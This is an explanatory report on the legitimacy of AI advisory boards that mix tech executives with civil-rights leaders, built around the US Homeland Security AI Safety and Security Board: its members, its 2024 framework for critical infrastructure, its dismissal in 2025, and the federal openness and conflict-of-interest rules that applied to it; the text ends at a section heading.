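# AI advisory boards that seat company chief executives beside civil-rights leaders: how membership affects their legitimacy

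## What are mixed boards, and what would make one legitimate?

A mixed board is an advisory body on AI that seats both company executives and civil-rights or other public-interest leaders. The clearest example is the US Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board (the Homeland Security board), which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Nvidia and Delta Air Lines, as well as the heads of civil-rights organisations.

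Mixed boards usually draw their members from three groups. Some members run technology companies, including frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Others run critical infrastructure, the services a society depends on, such as power, transport or communications. The rest lead civil-rights groups or similar organisations that speak for a broad social interest. A convener may add academics and public officials.

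A mixed board advises the minister or agency head who set it up, and that person can adopt, rewrite or ignore its recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security's official notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), describes the board's duties as "solely advisory in nature". *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) sets out a scale of public involvement in governing language models: comment periods and hearings for low-risk uses, citizen panels and workshops for medium-risk ones, and, for high-risk ones, "binding co-governance", in which stakeholder groups hold formal decision-making power, including vetoes. A mixed board does not have that power, whoever its members are.

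Some of a mixed board's advice is addressed to its own members' companies. A chief executive who helps to write a voluntary guideline can put it into practice without an official ordering it, which partly blurs the line between advice and decision.

### Why a convener wants each kind of member

Companies have technical knowledge that outsiders mostly lack about how they test a model before release, where it failed, and what they plan to build next. Satya Nadella of Microsoft promised to share what the company had learned and what it planned, in the members' statements that accompany SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). Sahoo and Chhawacharia add that companies have commercial knowledge of competitive pressures and what a safeguard costs to implement.

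Companies can also offer compliance. In *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2006), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf starts from the observation that people who think a government legitimate feel obliged to follow its policies, even against their own interests and even when they could easily escape punishment. There is no punishment for ignoring a voluntary guideline, so its convener relies heavily on that sense of obligation and hopes companies will feel it more strongly towards a text they helped to write.

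Infrastructure operators know what happens when software fails in a control room or at an airport. When Ed Bastian of Delta joined the Homeland Security board, he cited AI that already helped the airline assign crews and predict turbulence. Operators are also the developers' customers, so they have reason to ask awkward questions about reliability and about who pays when a product goes wrong. The two groups should not be counted as a single industry bloc on every issue.

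Civil-rights groups bring knowledge of discrimination and other harms that technical tests can miss. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) cites well-documented cases of algorithmic bias in hiring, facial recognition, loan appraisal and the prediction of reoffending. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, raised a similar concern about infrastructure when she joined the Homeland Security board, arguing that it helps to determine whether everyone has equal access to information, goods and services. Conveners tend to overlook the difference between civil-rights organisations and the communities affected, however. Sahoo and Chhawacharia list civil-society organisations, which offer advocacy and a long view, as a separate source of knowledge from affected communities, which have lived with the harm. The head of a national organisation can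 pass on evidence of that harm but has not necessarily lived with it.

Conveners also seek a broad membership because it looks like agreement. *Regulating Reality* (2025) is a study of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics, civil-society groups and media organisations. The study cites an earlier review that describes multistakeholder participation as a way to build consensus on norms. According to the study, however, it is difficult to link such collaboration to meaningful governance. Critics of mixed boards call this kind of participation co-optation, meaning that a body absorbs its critics and gains credibility from their presence without changing what it does.

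### Perceived and normative legitimacy

A board can be legitimate in two senses, and arguments about mixed boards often shift between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime was legitimate if the people living under it believed in it. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it meets a standard of justification, regardless of what anyone believes.

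A board has perceived legitimacy to the extent that people believe it has the right to do what it does and that its results should be accepted. It has normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance by a stated standard. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy but cannot settle whether a board is normatively legitimate, because respondents may be reacting to a list of famous names without knowing how the board works. They may also rate a careful board poorly because they dislike the industry it deals with.

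Some writers try to keep the two senses connected. The political theorist David Beetham, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that power is legitimate when someone can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, which is a stronger test than whether people believe it is legitimate. On that view, a researcher would ask the public what a fair board looks like and then check whether the actual board fits the description. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as an audience's judgement that power is exercised rightfully, but also requires credible representation, reasons that ordinary people can follow, and review that "has teeth". Seger and colleagues define legitimacy as acceptance that a decision process was fair and well considered, which is possible even among people who dislike the decision.

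It matters a good deal whose beliefs count toward the legitimacy of a board with civil-rights members. The philosopher Tommie Shelby, also cited in the encyclopedia, points out that political institutions often lack legitimacy in the eyes of oppressed minorities, who rightly see the social order as unjust. High average trust in a board could hide distrust among the people whose interests the civil-rights members are there to raise.

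Most of this theory concerns states, which can force people to obey. An advisory board can't, so it needs less justification than a state, but it still needs some. Scharpf argues that the need for legitimation grows with the importance of the interests a policy may violate. By that standard, a board needs little justification to recommend better record-keeping, but much more if its recommendations are likely to become the terms on which a utility may let software cut off a household's electricity.

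### Input, throughput and output

Scharpf, writing about the European Union, divided democratic legitimacy into government by the people and government for the people. Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third part for what goes on in the "black box" between them, which she described as governing with the people. The three terms carry over to boards fairly well:

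- **Input legitimacy** comes from who takes part, and from whether the body responds to what the people it affects want.
- **Throughput legitimacy** comes from how the process is run. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.
- **Output legitimacy** comes from how good the results are, that is, whether they solve problems people share.

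Scharpf uses "output" to mean that an institution is built so that its policies will generally serve the common interest, with protection against self-interested officials and special interests, not that people like a particular policy. A board full of companies with money at stake could therefore produce one excellent report and still be weak on output, since nothing in its design makes the next report likely to be as good.

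An invented case shows how a board can have good input and output legitimacy but poor throughput legitimacy. An energy ministry sets up a council on AI in the electricity grid with four seats for AI companies, four for utilities and four for civil-rights and consumer groups. Several hundred local organisations elect the last four members, which is good input for an appointed body. The council then meets in private and keeps no minutes. One developer's policy staff write the draft, and the other members receive its sixty pages the night before the vote, so throughput is very poor. But the report tells utilities to keep a manual override on any AI system that can disconnect homes, and the following winter the override prevents a large blackout. The output is good, at least on this occasion. With public hearings and published drafts, the same council might have produced a report too vague for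 any utility to act on.

Schmidt and Wood report that scholars often allow trade-offs between input and output legitimacy, so that effective policy can offset thin participation. Scharpf is more reserved and holds that strength in one never fully replaces the other. On throughput, Schmidt and Wood hold that good procedure cannot make up for poor results or missing participation, while bad procedure can cast doubt on both. In the grid council's case, even the override rule starts to look like something a company wanted once the public learns who wrote the draft.

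Schmidt and Wood also warn against treating their four criteria as a checklist, because including too many stakeholders of one kind, such as business, can do harm. They draw on work by the political scientist Sandra Kröger, who argues that interest groups need a reliable link to the people they represent. Her surveys and interviews found that anti-poverty and environmental groups at the European level were somewhat remote from the people they represented. For a mixed board, this suggests checking whether the civil-rights organisation consulted its members before its president endorsed the report.

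Schmidt and Wood discuss at length two critics of this focus on procedure. Jens Steffek doubts that popular disaffection with European government has much to do with procedure, and thinks procedural standards distract from more fundamental questions. Owen Parker argues that forums built to reach consensus always exclude somebody, and that who gets in limits what can be said. Parker's argument applies fairly well to AI boards. The Homeland Security board's first announced task was to recommend ways to ensure the "safe adoption" of AI in essential services. Someone who thought a given service should not adopt AI at all would have had to start by disputing the assignment, and better minutes would not have changed that. Schmidt and Wood accept much of the criticism, but reply that throughput was never meant to be the only standard of legitimacy.

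### Why a legitimate adviser may hold nobody to account

Accountability sounds like part of the same package, and in Schmidt's scheme it partly is, since a board with good throughput answers for its own work. Whether the board makes anyone else answer is a separate matter. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and it has three parts:

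1. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct.
2. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement.
3. The actor may face consequences.

The consequences can be informal, such as ruinous publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself, but they must be possible. Otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is merely providing information. He also argues that neither transparency nor consultation is enough for accountability, though people often confuse them with it. Publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. Consulting stakeholders before a decision may add to its legitimacy, but accountability concerns what somebody has already done.

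Suppose a frontier developer's chief executive sits on a mixed board and the company then releases a model that the civil-rights members consider discriminatory. The executive joined to give advice and has no duty to explain the release to the board. If another member asks about it, the executive can avoid answering, and no consequence has to follow. The convener is usually just as free to reject a recommendation without giving reasons. On the Homeland Security board, the Secretary held the clearest power to impose consequences, because members served "at the pleasure of the Secretary" and could be dismissed. Advisers can apply informal pressure by resigning and saying publicly why, but only if they have learned something worth saying and are free to say it.

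*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades AI governance arrangements separately on legitimacy and accountability, from strong to failing. In its scheme, legitimacy depends on democratic authorisation and public reasoning, while accountability fails if any one of Bovens's three conditions is absent. An advisory board that a legislature created after open debate, and that published its reasons, could do well on legitimacy and fail on accountability.

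### Knowledge and stake

The hardest problem in designing a mixed board is that the people who know most about frontier systems often have the most at stake in the board's advice, because they work for the companies that build the systems and frequently own part of those companies. A board without them may be guessing about models it has never seen, but including them risks regulatory capture, in which industry influence turns public policy toward private interests at the public's expense.

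U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), tries to combine industry expertise with safeguards against conflicts of interest. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Government bodies would choose some members, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint technical experts affiliated with AI developers or providers, unaffiliated experts, and specialists in testing models. The board would not necessarily be mixed, since the bill reserves no seat for civil-rights groups, though they could be included under a catch-all category. Members would have to publicly disclose their relevant financial and employment ties and stay out of deliberations and votes from which they or their employer "would directly and materially benefit".

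The difficulty arises in the board's first task, which is to develop a way of testing which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The bill defines a frontier model by such capabilities, and would require a provider to give the National Security Agency access to the model at least 21 days before release. An expert employed by a developer would therefore help set the threshold that determines whether the employer's next model falls under the rule. A strict reading of the recusal clause would exclude that expert, and the board would lose any experience the company has of running such tests. A looser reading, on which a benefit shared by every developer is not a "direct" one, would keep the expertise but also the conflict of interest. Unaffiliated experts would reduce that conflict, but they may know less about models that nobody outside the company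 has used.

### The question of mandate

Another objection is that nobody elected any of the members, however disinterested they are. Seger and colleagues note that participants in public-input exercises are generally self-selected, which gives the results only a "weak claim to democratic legitimacy". They rate panels of randomly selected citizens above both those exercises and multistakeholder bodies. The convener of a mixed board selects its members, which avoids self-selection but lets a minister choose the critics who are easiest to work with. In its notice, Homeland Security promised "a balanced membership", but an office of the same department was to judge the balance. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge a similar weakness in their own proposal, which has no clear method for identifying community representatives or establishing that they are legitimate.

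The usual defence is that advisers need no mandate because an accountable government makes the decision. Scharpf argues similarly that the independence of central banks and regulators is acceptable partly because legislation sets their purposes and elected majorities can reverse their choices. For an advisory board, this defence seems right as long as the official actually weighs the advice. It is much less convincing when the official adopts the recommendations whole or cites the membership list as evidence that the public agreed. Under the alternative that Seger and colleagues favour, the randomly selected panel would decide the recommendations after hearing from experts and stakeholders, including company executives and civil-rights leaders.

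## Who sat on the Homeland Security board, and what did it do?

The Homeland Security board originated in two sentences of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a committee to advise on security, resilience and incident response where critical infrastructure uses AI. Its members were to include "AI experts from the private sector, academia, and government, as appropriate".

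Civil-rights groups do not appear in those two sentences, although Biden promised elsewhere in the order to advance civil rights and to hold developers to standards against unlawful discrimination. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary, could have complied without appointing any civil-rights members, but he chose to include them.

Under another clause of the order, senior White House officials were to coordinate federal agencies' work towards making a separate set of AI safety guidelines for infrastructure mandatory, in whole or in part. The order gave the board no role in that work.

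### Terms of appointment

Mayorkas announced the members on 26 April 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security published the board's terms three days later. The board could have up to 35 members in addition to the Secretary, who chaired it without a vote and chose the vice chair. He appointed all the other members to two-year terms, which he could renew twice, and could dismiss them at any time. Nobody could apply, since the department stated that its notice was "not a solicitation for membership".

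Everyone on the board was a "representative member", which in US practice means they spoke for an organisation or interest and were not expected to give independent judgment. Mayorkas exempted the board from FACA, the federal law that governs advisory committees' balance, openness and records.

The department promised a balanced board but set no ratio between companies and other members and reserved no seats for anyone. It also said that the board would have diverse expertise and reflect "the diversity of the AI community", and that political affiliation would play no part in appointments. The board started with 22 members, which left 13 seats free. Mayorkas could have given all 13 to chief executives or to civil-rights groups without violating any numerical requirement in the notice.

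### The 22 members

The department's press release, which SecurityInfoWatch reprinted, lists all 22 members. Federal News Network's *DHS fills out AI safety board with big tech execs* lists the same names. The grouping below is provisional.

| Kind of member | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) |
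| Infrastructure and defence companies | 3 | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
| Civil-rights, public-interest and think-tank members | 5 | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
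| Public officials | 3 | Bruce Harrell (Mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (Governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy) |
| Academics | 1 | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University) |

The official list has Hewitt for the Lawyers' Committee, but some reports give a different name. Digital Watch's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft CEOs appointed to new federal AI advisory board*, for example, lists Kristen Clarke, Hewitt's predecessor there.

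Companies held 13 of the 22 seats, or 59 percent. Only Hewitt and Wiley led organisations that work mainly on civil rights, and by that measure company heads outnumbered civil-rights leaders 13 to 2. If Givens, Chowdhury and Turner Lee are also counted as civil-rights leaders, the ratio is 13 to 5.

Those last three are the hardest to classify. Turner Lee directs a research centre at a think tank and could equally be listed in the academic row with Li. Chowdhury was a chief executive, but her organisation evaluates AI systems and does not sell a frontier model. The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder* lists her with Wiley under "civil rights leaders and academics", a label too broad to settle which group she belongs in.

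The line between technology and infrastructure is also blurry. The US government treats information technology as one of sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing to companies in other sectors, so all three could reasonably move to the infrastructure row. Northrop Grumman is in that row because defence is another of the sixteen sectors, but its position has little in common with an airline's. Within the technology row, Federal News Network singled out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet, whose companies had already founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop standards for AI models.

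Surprisingly for a board on essential services, the list includes no electricity utility, water company, hospital or bank. It also includes no trade union, although Biden's order says that all workers "need a seat at the table" as AI changes their jobs. In the statements that the department published from new members, only Bastian, an employer, mentioned jobs.

### Who was missing, and the Secretary's reasons

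Most of the early criticism was about companies and people left off the board. Goldman (2024), in *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI*, pointed out that the board had no significant representation from open-source AI, meaning developers who release models that others can download and modify. The missing companies included Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, which makes the Llama models, and Elon Musk's xAI, which had released Grok-1 under an open-source licence, as well as Hugging Face and Databricks, two smaller companies that promote open models. "We were snubbed," wrote Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

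In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, explained why the lack of open-source representatives could affect the board's advice. Companies that sell access to closed models gain if the government discourages open ones, and a safety board gives them a respectable reason to recommend it. This worry is about a conflict between two groups of companies, only one of which had seats, rather than about industry in general. No one could expect the civil-rights members to argue for the group without seats.

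Other critics wanted people who would challenge the industry as a whole. The Stack noted that the board did not include Timnit Gebru or Margaret Mitchell, former Google researchers who had criticised how the large companies were developing AI, or anyone from the Allen Institute, which favours open research. Gebru said of the list that "foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement". The Stack also doubted that companies with billions invested in selling AI would recommend substantial limits on its use.

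Mayorkas said that he was personally involved in choosing the members. According to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*, he had "no hesitation" about Altman, whom some people had criticised. He left out social media companies because he saw their business as "a discrete line of endeavor" away from the centre of the board's work. He told ITPro and other outlets on a briefing call that it was very important to include the key developers because of their experience and their power over how AI develops. Goldman quotes him responding to the worry about corporate members by saying that they understood the mission and that it was not "about business development".

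Mayorkas's reason for leaving out social media companies applies to Facebook and Musk's X, but not to Meta and xAI as developers of AI models, which is how the open-source critics saw them. It is also irrelevant to the omission of Hugging Face and Gebru. His reply about business development relies on the executives' good intentions, but Thacker's point was about incentives, which well-meaning people also have. Mayorkas's argument was stronger when he cited the developers' power. Goldman herself accepted that a board on AI in infrastructure needs the companies that will supply that AI.

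Two facts make the absence of open-source companies look less serious. Biden's order dealt with open models separately, through a public consultation run by the Commerce Department, so their makers could also be heard outside the board. And judging by the published summaries, the board did not oppose open models in its eventual guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarises the relevant advice to developers as "use a risk-based approach when managing access to models", which both supporters and opponents of open models could accept. Homeland Security was itself using an open-source model in a trial to summarise law-enforcement reports, and it praised the flexibility the model gave staff.

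### The first meeting

The board first met on a Monday in early May 2024, and the department planned further meetings every quarter. Most public information about the first meeting comes from Mayorkas, who described it at a security conference in San Francisco. According to The Record's *Mayorkas*, members discussed the security of infrastructure and the civil-rights implications of Homeland Security's own use of AI. Several members, whom Mayorkas did not name, warned of a "potential perpetuation of implicit bias".

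He seems to have accepted the point, at least in public. In GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*, he reported that members had described civil rights and civil liberties as "part and parcel of safety". If the department had kept to that view, a power company's AI that wrongly flagged customers in one neighbourhood for disconnection would have counted as a safety failure even though the grid kept running. This idea of safety is broader than the order's wording about security and resilience requires.

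Members also raised more conventional problems. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* lists the lack of a common approach to deploying AI, flaws in physical security, and companies' reluctance to share information within their own industries. The first problem led to the board's main product.

### The framework of November 2024

On 14 November 2024, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the department released the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. It is a voluntary guide to who should do what when an essential service uses AI. The department said the board had identified the need for the guide and that the text resulted from "considerable dialogue and debate" among members.

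The framework deals with three kinds of risk:

- **Attacks using AI**, for example when hackers use a model to help them break into a pipeline's control system.
- **Attacks on AI systems**, for example when someone tampers with the software that a grid operator uses to forecast demand.
- **Failures of design or implementation**, where nobody attacks anything and the system simply works badly.

Baker McKenzie explains that the framework also ranks risks by how far the damage could spread. The lowest level covers failures at a single site that impair a service for local people. The next level covers failures across a whole sector, and the one above it covers failures that spread between sectors. The top level covers AI that helps someone build or use weapons, and AI with a "widespread impact to safety or rights". Because effects on rights reach the top level only when they are widespread, a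 biased system at one utility might start near the bottom.

The recommendations go to five groups. The table draws on Baker McKenzie's summary and on the department's release, which Intelligence Community News reprinted in *DHS releases secure AI for critical infrastructure framework*.

| Role | Examples of what the framework recommends |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers, control access, protect data centres, watch for suspicious activity and give people a clear way to report it |
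| AI developers | Build in security from the start, test for dangerous capabilities and bias, protect privacy, support independent assessments |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Keep human oversight, protect customers' data, tell the public how they use AI, share performance results with developers |
| Civil society | Help to develop standards, carry out research, educate policymakers and the public, inform the values behind AI systems |
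| Public sector | Advance standards through law and regulation, develop oversight, avoid discriminatory uses of AI, cooperate with other governments |

Developers get some of the most demanding recommendations. They should test their models for biases, failure modes, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, and check that the models are aligned with "human-centric values". They should also support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure or its customers. The department's release does not explain who counts as independent or when a risk becomes heightened, and a developer's answers to those two questions could greatly affect its compliance costs.

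In the release, "civil society" covers universities, research institutions and consumer advocates working on AI safety and security. Their tasks are to contribute to standards, study how to evaluate AI in infrastructure, promote technologies that protect privacy, and help shape the values and safeguards of AI systems. These tasks are useful, but none of those in Baker McKenzie's summary would entitle a civil-rights group to see a company's test results or to get an answer if it objected to a deployment. The group would have to rely on what developers and operators chose to disclose under their own parts of the framework.

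### Voluntary by design

Mayorkas called the framework "descriptive and not prescriptive" in Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure*. He said AI was changing too quickly for detailed instructions, and he wanted a "living document" that would change with the industry. He also hoped that widespread adoption could "ward off precipitous regulation" and legislation that did not move "at the speed of business". In Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*, he warned that premature rules could "suffocate our inventiveness".

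This is somewhat at odds with the text he was presenting. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that the framework recommends that governments use law and regulation to advance AI standards, and that such laws protect people's fundamental rights. Biden's order had also directed agencies to work on mandatory guidelines for infrastructure. Mayorkas may have meant only that bad laws should wait while good ones were developed. Still, a member who joined hoping for binding protection against discrimination would have heard the board's chair recommend the framework partly as a way to hold off regulation.

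The Stack's prediction that the companies would not propose substantial restrictions looks fairly accurate, but it is not clear that the companies were the reason the framework was voluntary. The board could only advise, and an incoming administration hostile to Biden's order made binding rules unlikely anyway, so a board of professors might also have produced a voluntary framework that November.

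### Whose ideas went into the text?

Some of the framework's recommendations resemble what the civil-rights members had asked for, which may reflect their influence. Several passages, including the bias tests for developers and the advice that public bodies "should not fund discriminatory technologies", fit Wiley's concern about equal access to services. The framework also advises public bodies to avoid uses of AI that produce discriminatory outcomes or infringe on privacy, which is close to the concerns members had raised in May about Homeland Security's own systems.

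When Wiley joined, she also warned about the spread of bias and hate speech online. The published summaries of the framework do not cover this. Mayorkas had ruled out social media companies as members on the day he announced the board, so the subject was probably off the agenda before Wiley attended a meeting.

The same comparison can be made for the industry. When Amodei joined the board, he said that Anthropic had pushed for safety tests of frontier systems, and the framework recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities. When the framework came out, Biometric Update quoted him praising its provisions for developers on evaluating capabilities, testing security and building secure internal systems. He did not mention the bias tests in that statement.

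Neither match proves influence, because both ideas were already government policy. Six months before the board had any members, Biden's order had defined adversarial testing of AI systems to include a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and called for evaluations of dangerous models. Baker McKenzie adds that the framework built on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an earlier White House statement of principles. Department staff could have written all of these passages from existing government documents. The civil-rights members may also have fought to keep the rights passages in, which would be real influence that the final text would not show.

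Mayorkas said more about the companies' part. He told reporters that industry was "intensely engaged" and had been "very, very helpful in ensuring that the guidelines are practical". This could mean that engineers removed unworkable advice, or that companies removed advice they disliked. Successive drafts with members' comments would show which reading is right and whether anyone tried to add a stronger role for civil society. The board was exempt from FACA, so that law did not require it to publish such records. The public evidence consists of the finished text, some statements members made on joining, and the recollections of Mayorkas, who chaired the meetings.

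### Endorsement and adoption

Mayorkas said that all 23 members of the board supported the framework's practices. That is one more than the April list, so he may have been counting himself or a later appointee. *U.S. DHS Unveils Framework for Safe AI Deployment in Critical Infrastructure* (Werner, 2024) quotes praise for the framework from IBM's Krishna and from Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, who was not on the April list.

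Werner and Biometric Update quote endorsements from three company heads and the Commerce Secretary, but none from a civil-rights member. The only evidence of those members' support in the coverage is Mayorkas's statement that everyone was in favour. He may well have been right, but support can range from enthusiasm to a decision not to object, and it is hard to tell which from the number of members in favour. Mayorkas still emphasised the board's breadth, telling reporters that it was "exceedingly rare" for leading developers to work directly with civil society on such issues.

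Some outside readers paid more attention to the companies than to the board's other members. The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients that the department had developed the framework "in collaboration with industry leaders". Baker McKenzie credited government, private industry and think tanks, and thought the framework likely to outlast the board because industry had contributed so much to it. The executives' names gave a lawyer advising a utility a reason to take the framework seriously, but the civil-rights members' names do not seem to have had the same effect, at least for this audience.

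Mayorkas expected members to put the guidelines into practice in their own organisations and to persuade others to follow, but the launch coverage does not report any company committing to a specific change by a set date. The board lost its members 67 days after the launch, which left very little time for an airline or a cloud provider to change how it buys or tests software.

Adoption would have been hard to measure even with more time. Baker McKenzie advised companies to compare the recommendations with their existing risk-management processes and consider adding whatever was missing. A competent cloud provider already does much of what the framework recommends, such as controlling access and guarding data centres, so a company could truthfully say that it followed the framework without having changed anything. Better evidence would be a practice that a company began after November 2024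 and attributed to the framework, such as publishing the results of a bias test for the first time.

### Dismissal and abolition

At the launch, Mayorkas said he "certainly" hoped the board would persist. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order that day. Also that day, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed all members of Homeland Security advisory committees, with immediate effect. Huffman's memo, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* adds that an unknown number of advisers had resigned before the memo went out.

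The AI board's members had served less than nine months of their two-year terms. Because they served at the Secretary's pleasure, Huffman did not have to find fault with their work, and the memo did not discuss it. Huffman dismissed Altman and Wiley in the same sentence of the memo as advisers on towing safety and Great Lakes pilots.

Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, objected in a letter of 29 January to Kristi Noem, the new Secretary. He accepted that every president has a right to choose advisers, but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss them all with no qualified replacements ready. He asked Noem to reinstate the members or appoint new ones quickly. His attached list of active committees still included the AI board, which by then had no members.

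Noem abolished the board effective 7 March. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) lists eight bodies, including the department's committee on data privacy and its main council for working with infrastructure companies. It cites Trump's February order calling for cuts to the federal bureaucracy and states that ending the eight bodies was in the department's best interest, but gives no separate reason for ending the AI board. The notice is therefore poor evidence that the new administration objected to the board's civil-rights members or companies in particular, since it closed several bodies with quite different memberships at once.

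Peters's list helps explain why these bodies were so easy to close. It gives each committee's legal basis and marks many of them as created by Congress. Seven of the eight abolished bodies appear on the list, and none is marked that way. The AI board's entry cites Biden's order, which Trump had revoked nine days before Peters wrote. A law could have required the department to keep a board on AI and infrastructure and to reserve seats on it for civil-rights groups. Such a law would not necessarily have protected the people in those seats, because Huffman's memo had also dismissed the members of committees that Congress created.

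## Which conflict-of-interest and openness rules apply?

Mayorkas made two choices that freed the Homeland Security board from most of the federal rules on advisers. He exempted it from FACA, which let it meet in private, and he appointed only representative members, who speak for their employers and fall outside the main federal law on financial conflicts of interest. He could have made either choice without the other, by closing the meetings but appointing members covered by the conflict law, or by opening the meetings and still appointing representatives.

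### What FACA requires

Congress passed FACA in 1972, partly because industry advisers had been meeting federal agencies in private. An agency with a committee under the Act has several duties:

- It writes a charter stating the committee's purpose, and renews it every two years if the committee is to continue.
- It appoints a membership that is "fairly balanced" in points of view and suited to the committee's work, and guards against undue influence by the appointing official or any special interest.
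- It announces each meeting in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead.
- It lets the public attend and submit written statements.
- It keeps detailed minutes and makes them available, along with drafts, working papers and reports.
- It sends a federal officer to every meeting, who can adjourn it.

The Act sets no ratio of industry members to others, and courts have found "fairly balanced" hard to apply. In 1989 the federal appeals court in Washington heard a complaint from consumer advocates that a food-safety committee had many industry members but no one representing consumers. The advocates lost, though the three judges disagreed about why. One found the committee balanced enough, another thought courts had no usable standard for judging balance, and the third would have ruled for the advocates.

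In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund won a ruling against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. Judge John Bates found the commission unbalanced and ordered it to stop work until it complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Homeland Security board would probably have survived a similar challenge from a civil-rights group, because civil-rights leaders sat on it, even though companies held most of the seats. A case about a missing point of view seems easier to win than one about a lopsided ratio, so open-source developers, who had no seat, might have had a stronger complaint.

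FACA also allows a fair amount of privacy. An agency can close all or part of a meeting on grounds listed in the Government in the Sunshine Act, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets. It must give its reasons in writing, and a committee that closes meetings must publish a summary of its work at least once a year. Drafting groups that report to the full committee, rather than directly to the agency, can usually meet in private too. An agency could therefore keep much of the drafting private without relying on those grounds.

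### The Secretary's exemption

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set up advisory committees and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The Secretary doesn't have to meet any test first, but must publish a notice stating the committee's purpose and members. The department had used the same power in 2006 for its main council with infrastructure companies, which Secretary Kristi Noem later abolished along with the AI board.

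In its notice for the AI board, the Department of Homeland Security gave its reason as "the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved". The same sentence appears twice, with no further explanation. The notice lists kinds of members but no names, which mattered little in practice because the department had already published the names in a press release.

Despite the exemption, anyone could still request the board's papers that the department held under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers federal agencies' records. FOIA lets agencies withhold confidential business information and internal deliberations, but the protection for internal deliberations may be weaker for a board made up of representatives. In 2001, in a dispute over water in the Klamath basin, the Supreme Court ruled that certain tribes' communications with the Interior Department did not count as internal,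 because the tribes were arguing for their own interests. A chief executive who joins a board expressly to speak for a company is in a similar position, although a court would have to decide whether the comparison holds.

### EPIC's lawsuit over an earlier AI commission

The closest thing to a test case involves the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the Commission, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, asked for the Commission's records and for access to its meetings. It got neither and sued in September 2019.

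In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the Commission was an agency under FOIA and had to answer requests for its records. The government then argued that FACA did not apply, because a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020 and held that the Commission had to comply with both laws. The Commission later held its full meetings online and open to the public.

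EPIC won the second ruling because Congress had not exempted the Commission from FACA. The same claim against the Homeland Security board would very likely have failed once the department invoked section 871. That would have left FOIA, which is a poor substitute for an open meeting because requesters get documents afterward, often late and redacted, and can't use them to comment on a draft that members have already approved. The board existed for less than a year, and a contested request could easily have taken longer than that.

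### The case for secrecy, and the reply

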